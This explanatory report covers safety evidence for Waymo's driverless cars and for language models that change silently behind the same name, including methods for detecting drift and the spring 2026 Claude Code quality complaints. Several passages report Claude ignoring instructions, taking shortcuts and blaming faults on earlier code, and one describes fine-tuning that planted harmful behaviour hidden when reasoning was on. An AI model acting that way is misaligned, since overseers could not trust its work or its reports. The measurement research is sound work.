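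Waymo also now drives enough miles to publish results for shorter periods. It reported an 82% reduction in injury crashes at 170 million miles, at 220 million (Waymo, 2026) and at 271 million. These figures are cumulative, so the older miles can hide a recent change. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*, gives the total at the end of March as 707 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. By the end of June the total was 841, a difference of 134.

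The rounded percentages imply that Waymo's cars had about 28 injury crashes between April and June, where human drivers would have had about 162. This assumes that Waymo did not revise its earlier figures. The reduction is 83%, with an interval of roughly 75% to 88%, so the cars were much safer than human drivers by this measure. But if Waymo's crash rate had doubled that quarter, the cumulative reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 79%, and few readers would have noticed.

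### School buses in Austin

A new version can also introduce a fault that causes no crashes at all, as Waymo's software release of 20 August 2025 did.

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children with its red lights flashing. Waymo's software had a feature to keep its cars from blocking buses. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, some cars stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were in its way, and drove on while its stop arm was still out. Waymo gave this explanation in an NHTSA form, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

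Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. That month, an Atlanta television station showed footage of a Waymo car passing a school bus, according to The Robot Report. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, and its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) gives "Media Reports" as the reason. None of the incidents had involved a collision, so the crash-reporting order did not cover them.

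Much of the other evidence came from the school district in Austin, whose buses carry cameras that photograph passing vehicles. In November the district listed 19 violations by Waymo cars. In one, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the district counted at least five violations after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. Waymo sent the new software to its cars between 5 and 17 November, so some of the cars in those later violations may not have received it yet.

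That explanation can't cover a case on 12 January 2026, which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal accident investigator, describes in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan, nearly 1,200 miles away, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. The software update could not have prevented this mistake because the error came from the worker, a different part of the deployed system.

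Five human drivers passed the same bus during that stop. Like a raw crash count, the district's list cannot give a rate, because it omits how many stopped buses Waymo's cars encountered. Nineteen violations would be a rate of 3.8% in 500 encounters but about 0.1% in 20,000. Waymo says its updated software does better than human drivers around school buses, and that may well be true. A regulator still has good reason to act on a fault that every car in a fleet shares, because one correction can remove it from all of them.

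### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. Its comparison with human drivers excludes freeways because the cars have driven too little on them, so the 82% figure doesn't show how safely they drive there.

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco area drove between cones into lanes where people were working. Self Driving Cars 360 takes these cases from Waymo's recall filing. Waymo stopped using freeways in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. A letter from NHTSA shows that a permanent remedy was still in development when the recall was issued. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that the cars returned to freeways in July.

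Eight more cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo narrowed the conditions for freeway driving on 6 November, but three of its cars drove into a construction zone on 9 November. These figures come from a later recall filing, summarised in Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. Another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

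On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard". According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department stressed that the new incidents came after an earlier restriction and corrective action. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide.

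Waymo emphasised that none of the recent incidents had caused a collision or an injury, but this is weak evidence of safety. With no collisions in 11 incidents, the chance of one each time a car enters a closed lane could still be as high as about 24%. Three of the cars also entered the same closure, so the incidents were not independent, which weakens the evidence further. The department did not need a crash rate to decide that cars should stay out of lanes where people are working on foot.

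### What happened after each fix

Two other recalls in 2026 concerned floods and hand signals. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that slowed for flooded lanes on faster roads but did not always stop. All the cars had received an interim remedy when the report was filed. SFist (2026) reported that Waymo suspended service in four cities two weeks later because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas.

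The recall over hand signals followed a crash that TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* dates to 8 May. A car had stopped for a police officer directing traffic. Other vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors, and the car drove into the junction and collided with another vehicle. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November.

| Problem | What Waymo changed | What happened next |
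|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | New software, 5 to 17 November 2025 | More violations, including one after a remote worker's mistake |
| Entering flooded lanes | Interim remedy by 6 May 2026 | Cars entered flooded areas again that month |
| Entering freeway construction zones | Freeway pause in May 2026, corrections before the return in July | Eight cars entered closed lanes in October and early November |
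| Entering closed freeway lanes | Tighter operating limits, 6 November 2026 | Three more cars did so on 9 November |
| Forgetting an officer's signal to stop | New software, complete by 6 November 2026 | Too early to judge |

The problem returned after four of the five changes. A single recurrence is enough to show that a problem has not gone away, even without mileage data. The changes may still have helped by making each problem rarer, since the number of miles driven was growing.

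NHTSA is now investigating whether the school-bus update failed. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that NHTSA opened a review of nearly 3,000 cars in November 2026, and that most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place. To judge the update, NHTSA would need to separate the violations by cause and compare how many occurred per school bus the cars met before and after the update.

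### Whether compliance data can support safety claims

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, a paper from September 2026, uses driverless cars to argue that data collected for regulators are not enough on their own to compare deployed systems. Even if a company reports every crash accurately, researchers may still be unable to tell whose cars are safer. The paper proposes that evaluators first draw up an "evaluation contract" stating the capability they want to judge, the opportunities for failure, the conditions covered, how the data were produced, and who controlled the data.

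Waymo's record supports the argument for combining observation, records and measurement. Crashes are only part of safe driving, as the school bus incidents showed. NHTSA's crash reports contain no mileage, and the reporting rules changed in June 2025. The published comparison does not cover freeways. Waymo has an interest in the result and controls the most detailed data, and even the IIHS researchers had to use its mileage figures.

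But the same reports can support a narrower claim when researchers add mileage, human crash records and a correction for unreported crashes: on surface streets in the cities studied, Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The paper allows for this, since it treats an earlier Waymo study of 7.14 million miles as stronger evidence than raw counts. But it is a position paper and estimates no crash rates, so it does little to show how much each problem matters. Correcting for unreported crashes changes Waymo's result modestly, from 74% to 82%, while ignoring mileage could make a growing fleet look more dangerous every year even as its crash rate fell.

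An evaluation contract would probably not have uncovered the school-bus fault, because it starts from a claim and few evaluators would have thought to make one about school buses before the autumn of 2025. NHTSA's crash reports, which are meant to help find defects, did not reveal it either. They work well when there is a collision. After a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report within five days. Regulators depend on bus cameras, police, passengers and the company's own monitoring to learn about dangerous driving that ends without a crash. California has adopted rules that make companies report more kinds of safety problem, which should help to fill this gap but will make new figures harder to compare with old ones.

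## Language models that change behind the same name

Developers can usually change a language model without telling anyone, so users have to find out for themselves whether the model they tested last month is the one they are using now. By contrast, when Waymo recalls its driving software, regulators publish a notice explaining the fault.

The GPT-5 test results that reversed between August and October 2025 came from an alias, a name that OpenAI could point at a new version. Other names refer to a snapshot, which is one fixed version. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change to any layer of a system that affects behaviour and that the provider does not publicly tie to a named version and date.

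### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In the summer of 2023, many users believed that GPT-4 was getting worse. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared OpenAI's March and June snapshots of GPT-4. They asked each snapshot whether 500 numbers were prime, and accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports. The share of coding answers that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%.

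Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University replied in a blog post, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, that these tests showed changed behaviour rather than lost ability. A model acquires its abilities mainly during a long, expensive first stage of training, which companies do not repeat for an update. Fine-tuning, a cheaper later stage, affects which of those abilities the model displays.

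All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%, and one that always answered "composite" (non-prime) would have scored zero. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". If the March version answered "prime" 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4% of the time, whatever the number, both would score 50% on a test with equal numbers of primes and composites.

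Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers to their own test and still found a drop, from 84% to 51%. The choice of numbers probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor used only composites with no factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. But about 95% of the composites in their range, 1,000 to 20,000, do have such a factor, and Chen and colleagues included easy ones such as 16,450. The March version could apparently recognise many of these as composite by working through the steps, whereas the June version had largely stopped writing out steps, even when asked to. This still counts as a change in behaviour rather than ability, since another prompt might have brought the steps back. But Narayanan and Kapoor's verdict that all the versions were "equally awful" holds only for hard numbers.

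The coding result had a simpler cause. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, and the website that tested the code could not run it with them. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version got 70% of answers right, up from 52% for the March version. A person copying the code by hand would have been better off with the June version, but a company whose software ran the raw output would have had a broken product. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that, for users, a change in behaviour can be as disruptive as a loss of ability.

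### Testing whether anything has changed

OpenAI had given the March and June snapshots different names, so Chen and colleagues knew they were comparing two versions. A change under a single name is harder to detect, because even an unchanged model may give different answers to the same question.

In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) describe a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 that passed all its tests one day and failed one the next. They suspected an unannounced change to Anthropic's infrastructure. But they ran each prompt only three to five times, and some prompts had passed in one run and failed in another, so the difference may have been due to chance.

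*Model Equality Testing* (2024), by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, treats the problem as a statistical comparison of two samples. The evaluator assumes that a model's answers in June and July come from the same distribution, collects answers from both months, measures how much they differ, and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. If that would happen very rarely, the evaluator concludes that something has changed.

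Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to opinion questions between March and June, while two runs of the same snapshot differed on only 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports scores that chatbots gave presidential actions twice a day. Each chatbot's scores differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. But the chatbots could search the web, so changes in the news, rather than in the models, may explain the difference.

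### Tracking log probabilities

Comparing full answers every hour is expensive because it takes many requests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a much cheaper method that needs only one token of output.

Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), a language model calculates a probability for every possible token. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer. The evaluator sends the letter "x", asks for a one-token reply, and records the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These values vary slightly even if the model stays the same, because the server processes each request alongside other people's and may use different hardware. The evaluator therefore repeats the request *N* times in each period.

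The next step is to average each token's log probability within each period. If a token is missing from one response's list, the evaluator gives it the lowest value on that list, since its true value cannot be higher. The size of the change is the mean absolute difference between the averages:

*S* = (1/*n*) × Σ |*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*|

Here *n* is the number of tokens, and *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the averages for token *i* in the two periods. This is an invented example with three tokens:

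| Token | Average on Monday | Average on Tuesday | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hello | −0.40 | −0.46 | 0.06 |
| Hi | −1.60 | −1.45 | 0.15 |
| It | −2.90 | −2.99 | 0.09 |

The mean difference, *S*, is 0.10. The evaluator uses a permutation test to check whether that is more than noise. She pools all 2*N* responses, divides them at random into two groups of *N*, recalculates *S*, and repeats this many times. Any difference between the shuffled groups is due to chance. If only 3 shuffles in 1,000 produce an *S* of 0.10 or more, the *p*-value is 0.003, and the model has probably changed. If 200 do, there is little evidence of a change.

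One token can be enough to detect a change because fine-tuning or compressing a model usually alters all its weights. That shifts the probabilities slightly, even for a prompt unrelated to the update.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models. They made each version by fine-tuning a model, adding noise to its weights or removing some of its weights. The accuracy figure in the table is the chance that a method gives a higher score to an altered model than to an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs are for hourly sampling at GPT-4.1's prices.

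| Method | Accuracy (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| Scores on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for the first two methods overlap, so the clearest advantage of log-probability tracking over the algebra test is that it costs less than a thousandth as much. It also detected much smaller changes, including a single step of fine-tuning.

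### Changes on live services

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. An endpoint is one model as one provider serves it. They flagged a change only if *S* was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also above 1.0, which corresponds to the probabilities changing by a factor of about 2.7. They used this strict rule because flagging every hour with a *p*-value below 0.05 would produce about 438 false alarms a year on a single unchanged endpoint.

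This rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Across all the monitoring, that is 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes occurred at random at that rate, a six-month study of one endpoint would have about a 35% chance of including at least one. The rate varied a lot between providers: OpenAI's 19 endpoints had no flagged changes in a combined 6.9 years of monitoring, although that is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.4 a year. The method can detect very small changes in the laboratory, but the strict rule used in this monitoring would have missed most of them.

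No outside record confirmed the 37 suspected changes. Chauvin and colleagues asked four of the providers about suspected changes. Two did not reply, and two said they could not share details, though one of these, Nebius AI, added that it makes changes regularly. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models whose weights anyone can download. Publishing the weights does not oblige a hosting company to keep running the same version, though users might expect such models to be especially stable.

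Log-probability tracking works only if the provider returns log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a method that needs only the tokens themselves.

One way to detect a change in a model is to use "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. Even at the lowest temperature, a setting that makes a model choose the most likely token, small fluctuations decide which of the tied tokens appears. A slight change to the model breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time. To find border inputs, the evaluator sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. The evaluator samples each border input 50 times as a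 reference, then samples it again later to see whether the mix of answers has changed.

Chauvin and colleagues used up to five border inputs per endpoint and took three new samples for each. An unchanged model with an even two-way tie would give the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time, so seeing this for one input is weak evidence of a change. It would happen for all five inputs only about once in 1,000 checks. In laboratory tests, the method reached an accuracy of 0.90 for about $2.20 a year. The best earlier method that used only tokens reached 0.88 but cost $67.

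On live services, the researchers found border inputs for 78% of 131 endpoints. In a separate run, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and identified eight changes. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which Together AI, a hosting company, redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. A customer who had not read the changelog would have kept requesting the old model by name and received answers from the new one.

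### What an alarm leaves open

These tests can show that something has changed, but not what changed or whether it matters. On one endpoint that Chauvin and colleagues monitored, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because the provider made a superficial change to the software that converts text into tokens. Other changes are harmful but unintended. In 2025, Anthropic took weeks to find infrastructure bugs that were degrading some of Claude's answers.

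Honest providers also run the same model in different ways, for instance on different hardware, so a test that treats all such differences as cheating will raise false alarms. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test that allows for these differences. It stayed within its false-alarm limit on all 26 ordinary honest endpoints they tried, and could detect a provider that secretly sent 10% of requests to another model. Such a test is useful to a customer who suspects fraud, but it may be designed to ignore changes that would affect a researcher's results. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitoring service that found large differences in stability between providers of nominally the same model.

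An evaluator who cannot tell why a model's results changed should report only that they changed. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes a plan to repeat a fairness audit on a dated GPT-4.1 snapshot with character-for-character identical prompts. It would report any difference only as a change in the outputs returned under that name, since the audit could not show whether the weights or something else had changed.

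Whether a change matters depends on what people use the model for. Chishti and colleagues recommend that companies write down their product's requirements and test an updated model against them before adopting it. For example, a company might require that 95% of database code passes its tests and that every structured output is in the right format. The company could use a cheap monitor to decide when to run these more expensive tests.

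### How large a change in behaviour could a test miss?

A safety test needs about 4,000 independent answers from each version of a model to reliably distinguish a 0.4% rate of bad behavior before an update from a 0.9% rate afterwards, even though the second rate is about double the first, according to Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Kaplan's method borrows the checks that a laboratory makes on a scale before trusting it.

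One check is a null test, which samples the same model twice and compares the results. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Kaplan's main set had 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether a model would decline money, access or influence that its task did not require. An AI grader classified the answers. Across 40 null tests, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40, the number expected by chance.

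The noise determines the smallest change that the test can reliably detect, which Kaplan defines as the change it would detect 80% of the time. This is 2.8 times the standard error, or about 3 points if the standard error is 1.1 points. Detecting a change half that size takes four times as many questions. A better AI grader would help much less, because grading errors accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability.

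Kaplan also made changes of known strength, much as a laboratory checks a scale with a 100-gram weight. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 6,000 medical answers and varied the share that was subtly harmful. The table shows how much less often each version gave the responsible answer than a version trained only on correct medical advice. Kaplan tested each version with step-by-step reasoning on and then off.

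| Harmful share of training answers | Change with reasoning on (points) | Change with reasoning off (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the version trained on 75% harmful advice looked almost the same as the one trained on good advice. Kaplan reports such results as a bound rather than as "no change". Here, any change was probably no more than 3 points in either direction, not counting differences between servers, which could add as much as about 3 more. But the same weights scored 30 points lower with reasoning off. The training had changed the model, but most of the change didn't appear in its answers when reasoning was on.

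In another experiment, just 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the 75% version's change from about 21 points to 5. The model's reasoning was about as responsible as its answers, so as far as Kaplan could tell, it was not planning something harmful and then hiding it. One possible explanation is that the harmful training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly affected the model's answers when it did not reason first. Another is that reasoning allowed the model's original safety training to influence its answers again.

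The experiment used two small open models and tested most proportions of harmful data with only one training run. Kaplan did not test any provider's actual updates, so nobody knows whether reasoning hides changes as well in the largest models. The practical advice is still sound, because companies often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money, and a test with reasoning on is weak evidence about a product that runs with it off.

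Providers may also change how much a model reasons without changing its name. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) repeatedly tested a Claude model that Anthropic documents as a fixed snapshot. In June the model reasoned before 59% of its answers. When the researchers later requested maximum effort to try to restore its June behaviour, it reasoned before every answer. One part of the bias they were measuring had halved while a closely related part had stayed the same, so a single overall score could have hidden the change. Kaplan similarly found no clear overall change across seven kinds of behaviour in a preliminary experiment, although responsible answers to the questions about money, access and influence had fallen by about 18 points.

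The researchers conclude that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior" and recommend recording the date of every test as well as the model's name. They could not check whether the weights had stayed fixed, but their advice applies either way.

### What providers put on record

Complete release notes could settle many of these questions. During the argument over GPT-4, Willison (2023) said that the lack of release notes "may be the biggest story here", because nobody can build dependable software on a platform that changes without documentation.

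To find out how much providers disclose now, Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that sell access to their own models. Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions on subjects such as version names, changelogs, model retirement and safety evaluations. One researcher scored all the companies from public documents and ordinary API access, and saved a source and a quotation for every score. Where current documents were missing or had changed, the scorer used Internet Archive copies up to a year old. The other researcher checked whether the evidence supported the scores, but did not score the companies independently.

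The average score was 16.4 out of 37. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8. The individual answers matter more than the totals, which combine very different kinds of disclosure.

| What the company does | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Uses version numbers or dates in model names | 9 |
| Maintains a changelog or release notes | 8 |
| Publishes quantitative safety results | 7 |
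| Documents a way to request a fixed snapshot | 5 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias refers to | 2 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its changelog | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1 |
| Lets outsiders match the served model to its evaluation | 0 |

Companies document new models and prices much more thoroughly than changes to existing models. Only three or four of the nine companies (the paper gives both figures) describe how an existing model's behaviour has changed. This matters most for aliases such as deepseek-chat, which DeepSeek used for ten documented releases in 19 months.

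Even good documentation can leave it unclear whether safety results apply to the version of a model that people use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives detailed results for gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking but doesn't specify which of the dated snapshots in its API, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, produced them. Anthropic came closest to solving this problem, since it names fixed versions and says that it evaluated the final release of Claude Opus 4.7. But some of its results on dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including ones without safeguards.

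Anthropic's zero on the last question in the table also depends on a strict standard. A reader can match many of Anthropic's published results to a model name, but has to trust the company that the name still refers to the same weights, instructions and filters. Abraham and Bucknall want outsiders to be able to check this. They point to Replicate, a hosting company that labels each version with a code calculated from its contents, so any change produces a different code. The codes make accidental mix-ups easy to notice, but a customer still has to trust Replicate to run the version it reports.

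The records are even less complete for chatbots. None of the seven companies that run a comparable chatbot disclosed which snapshot its chatbot was using. Some companies, including Anthropic, have published the system prompts (the standing instructions) of their chat products, and comparing old and new copies can reveal changes that no release note mentions. But an outsider cannot confirm that a published prompt is the one in use, so the Scorecard leaves out the content of prompts. According to Chauvin and colleagues, altered system prompts reached users of the chatbot Grok on X three times in 2025, and its developer, xAI, blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and the third on a bad update.

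Outsiders could fill some of these gaps with their own tests, but six of the nine companies have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or might be read as restricting it. Cohere, which had the highest percentage score once Abraham and Bucknall excluded questions that did not apply to it, explicitly forbids benchmarking. The researchers propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research or oversight.

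They also propose rules for when a company must act on a change. A large shift in abilities or refusals would require a new safety evaluation, a smaller drift in behaviour would require updated documentation, and any change to instructions, filters or routing would go into a public log. The proposed thresholds are only illustrations, and companies might learn to keep their scores steady on the official test while behaviour changed elsewhere. A rule based on drift would also need a test with known precision. If two samples of an unchanged model typically differ by 3 points, as in Kaplan's null tests, a 2-point threshold would often require companies to document changes that had not happened.

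## The decline of Claude Code in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, many programmers complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become careless and forgetful. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three changes in the harness. The weights had stayed the same, so anyone who tested the models directly through Anthropic's API would probably have found nothing wrong.

### Three overlapping changes

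Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, gives these dates and symptoms:

| Change | Dates | Models | Whom it affected | Symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | People who kept the default setting | Claude seemed less intelligent |
| Caching bug | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | People who returned to a session after more than an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool, usage limits running out early |
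| Length limit in the instructions | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Users of these models generally | Worse code |

The effort setting controls how long the model reasons. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks. A notice in the program announced that medium was the new default. Most users kept it even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find, which is weak evidence that they were happy with it. In a Hacker News discussion with Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, one user said that the quality of the output had plunged before they learned of the change, and that they lost about a day's work.

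The caching bug came from an attempt to save tokens. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with each new message, so that the reasons for its previous edits remain available. Anthropic's servers cache a processed copy of the conversation, which reduces the computation needed for the next request, but they discard it when a session has been idle for a while. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when somebody resumed a session after more than an hour, but the program deleted it again at every later turn and kept only the most recent block.

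Suppose Claude works out before lunch that a function is slow for a good reason. After lunch it can still see the function and its own edits but not the reason, so it may try to fix the slowness. The repeated deletions also stopped the servers from reusing their cached copies, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits early.

The length limit was an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic added it because Opus 4.7, released the same day, was wordy. It also raised the default effort level for people who switched to Opus 4.7 (Anthropic, 2026). A user whose results changed that week could not easily tell whether the model, the effort level or the instructions were responsible.

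Anthropic's records show that the dates in the table do not apply to all users. According to Claude Code's changelog, the update of 7 April restored high effort only for Team, Enterprise, API-key and cloud customers. Pro and Max subscribers on the two older models got it back in the week of 20 April, according to Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026). For Max subscribers who stayed on Opus 4.6, the lower default therefore lasted about seven weeks instead of five and overlapped with both other changes. An evaluator who treated the days after 10 April as a clean baseline would have included many sessions still running at medium effort.

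Anthropic announced the lower effort in the changelog on 4 March, but did not list the caching change or the length limit there. Those two changes were silent updates, as Abraham and Bucknall define the term, until Anthropic published its account.

### Complaints that Anthropic could not reproduce

Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from the usual variation in user feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of Claude Code reproduced the problems. Some employees were using a version built for testing new features, which differed slightly from the one customers had.

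Users' complaints were more informative about symptoms than about causes. In mid-April, Fortune (2026) reported many developers' complaints that Claude increasingly ignored instructions, took inappropriate shortcuts and made mistakes in complex work. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes widespread speculation that Anthropic had deliberately weakened Claude to cut costs or to free computing power for newer models. Anthropic denied that computing limits caused the change in effort. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because shorter reasoning saves computing power whatever the motive.

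Counting complaints could not measure the size of the decline either, because people who have read that a product is getting worse are more likely to notice its faults and report them. But the users who complained early were right that something had changed, and Anthropic published an explanation about seven weeks after the first change. Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response, and several said they had cancelled their subscriptions.

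### Laurenzo's session files

The most detailed evidence from outside Anthropic came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, who opened issue 42796 on Claude Code's GitHub page. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reports her view that Claude had worked better in January but now ignored instructions and suggested incorrect fixes. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) credits the data analysis to Ben Vanik, who posted the full text as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). Claude wrote that text from Vanik's logs.

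Claude Code stores a file on the user's computer for each session, with the messages, the tool calls and, at the time, the visible reasoning. The analysis covered 6,852 of these files and 234,760 tool calls, from 30 January to 1 April. These are some of its counts:

| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
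| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These counts from ordinary work are good evidence that Claude's behaviour changed in these projects, because several measures changed in the same direction, including how often the user stepped in to stop Claude. An agent that edits a file without reading it is more likely to break the surrounding code, though the analysis did not test whether the finished code was worse.

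The size of the change is less certain. The 6.2% in the first column represents only 72 edits, which implies a total of about 1,160, compared with about 14,900 in the last column. All of these edits seem to come from one engineer, who ran one to three sessions at a time in February. In March the engineer ran five to ten or more, across ten projects, and agents often handed research to other agents. If one agent reads a file and another edits it, a count made separately for each agent will record an edit without a read. Laurenzo said that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences, according to TechRadar (2026), but the files are not enough to confirm that.

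Some of the most striking figures are the weakest evidence. Vanik wrote a script that blocked Claude from stopping when it used phrases such as "good stopping point" or blamed a fault on earlier code. The script reportedly caught 173 cases after 8 March and none before. But Vanik wrote it in response to the behaviour, so the lack of earlier catches is little evidence that the behaviour was new, and the same analysis lists six occasions before 8 March when the user had to correct Claude for dodging responsibility. The cases also add up to 149 by category and 176 by day, neither of which matches the reported 173.

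The analysis also reports that requests to Anthropic's servers rose 80-fold between February and March, from 1,498 to 119,341, while the number of user prompts hardly changed. But it counts 5,608 prompts in February, and a prompt normally needs at least one request. Many of February's requests must be missing, so neither the 80-fold rise nor the estimate of wasted money that Vanik's text bases on it is reliable.

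Timing is the main obstacle to confirming Anthropic's explanation with these files. Claude read 6.3 files per edit in the week of 2 February and 3.2 in the week of 23 February. After 4 March the weekly figure was between 1.6 and 2.5. About three-quarters of the fall from 6.6 to 2.0 had therefore happened before the first of Anthropic's three changes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) concludes that the symptoms Laurenzo reported align closely with the three causes. The later part of the decline could fit the lower effort, but the files end on 1 April, so they include less than a week of the caching bug and none of the length limit.

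Later updates to Claude Code also make the count of file reads harder to compare over time. On 27 March Anthropic changed how the program handles repeated reads of an unchanged file, and from 1 April Claude could edit a file after viewing it with an ordinary system command instead of the reading tool. Neither update can explain the fall up to 23 March, but an analysis extended into April would have to account for both.

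### The dispute about hidden reasoning

In the issue, Laurenzo blamed the decline on a change that hid the model's reasoning from users. The share of hidden reasoning in the session files rose from 1.5% on 5 March to 58% on 8 March and 100% by 12 March. Laurenzo dated the drop in quality to 8 March and treated it as closely linked to the hiding of the reasoning.

Cherny replied that the change affected only the interface. Claude reasoned as before, but the program no longer stored the text of its reasoning locally. A model that searched the local files for reasoning and found none might wrongly conclude that Claude had stopped reasoning.

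Vanik's analysis had partly allowed for the hidden reasoning. Each block of reasoning carries a coded signature, and in 7,146 blocks where the reasoning was visible, the signature's length had a 0.97 correlation with the length of the text. The signature remained after the text was hidden, so its length could still be used to estimate the text's length, provided the relationship held. By this estimate, the typical block fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 560 in the first days of March. The estimate was 600 after Anthropic had hidden all the reasoning.

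These figures support Cherny on the main point. The estimated length of Claude's reasoning barely changed while it was being hidden, so hiding it probably did not make Claude reason less. But the figures also support Laurenzo's complaint that Claude had been reasoning less since February. Cherny named two changes that could have contributed, the lower default effort and adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason at each turn. Only adaptive thinking, introduced with Opus 4.6 on 9 February, came early enough to explain the February fall.

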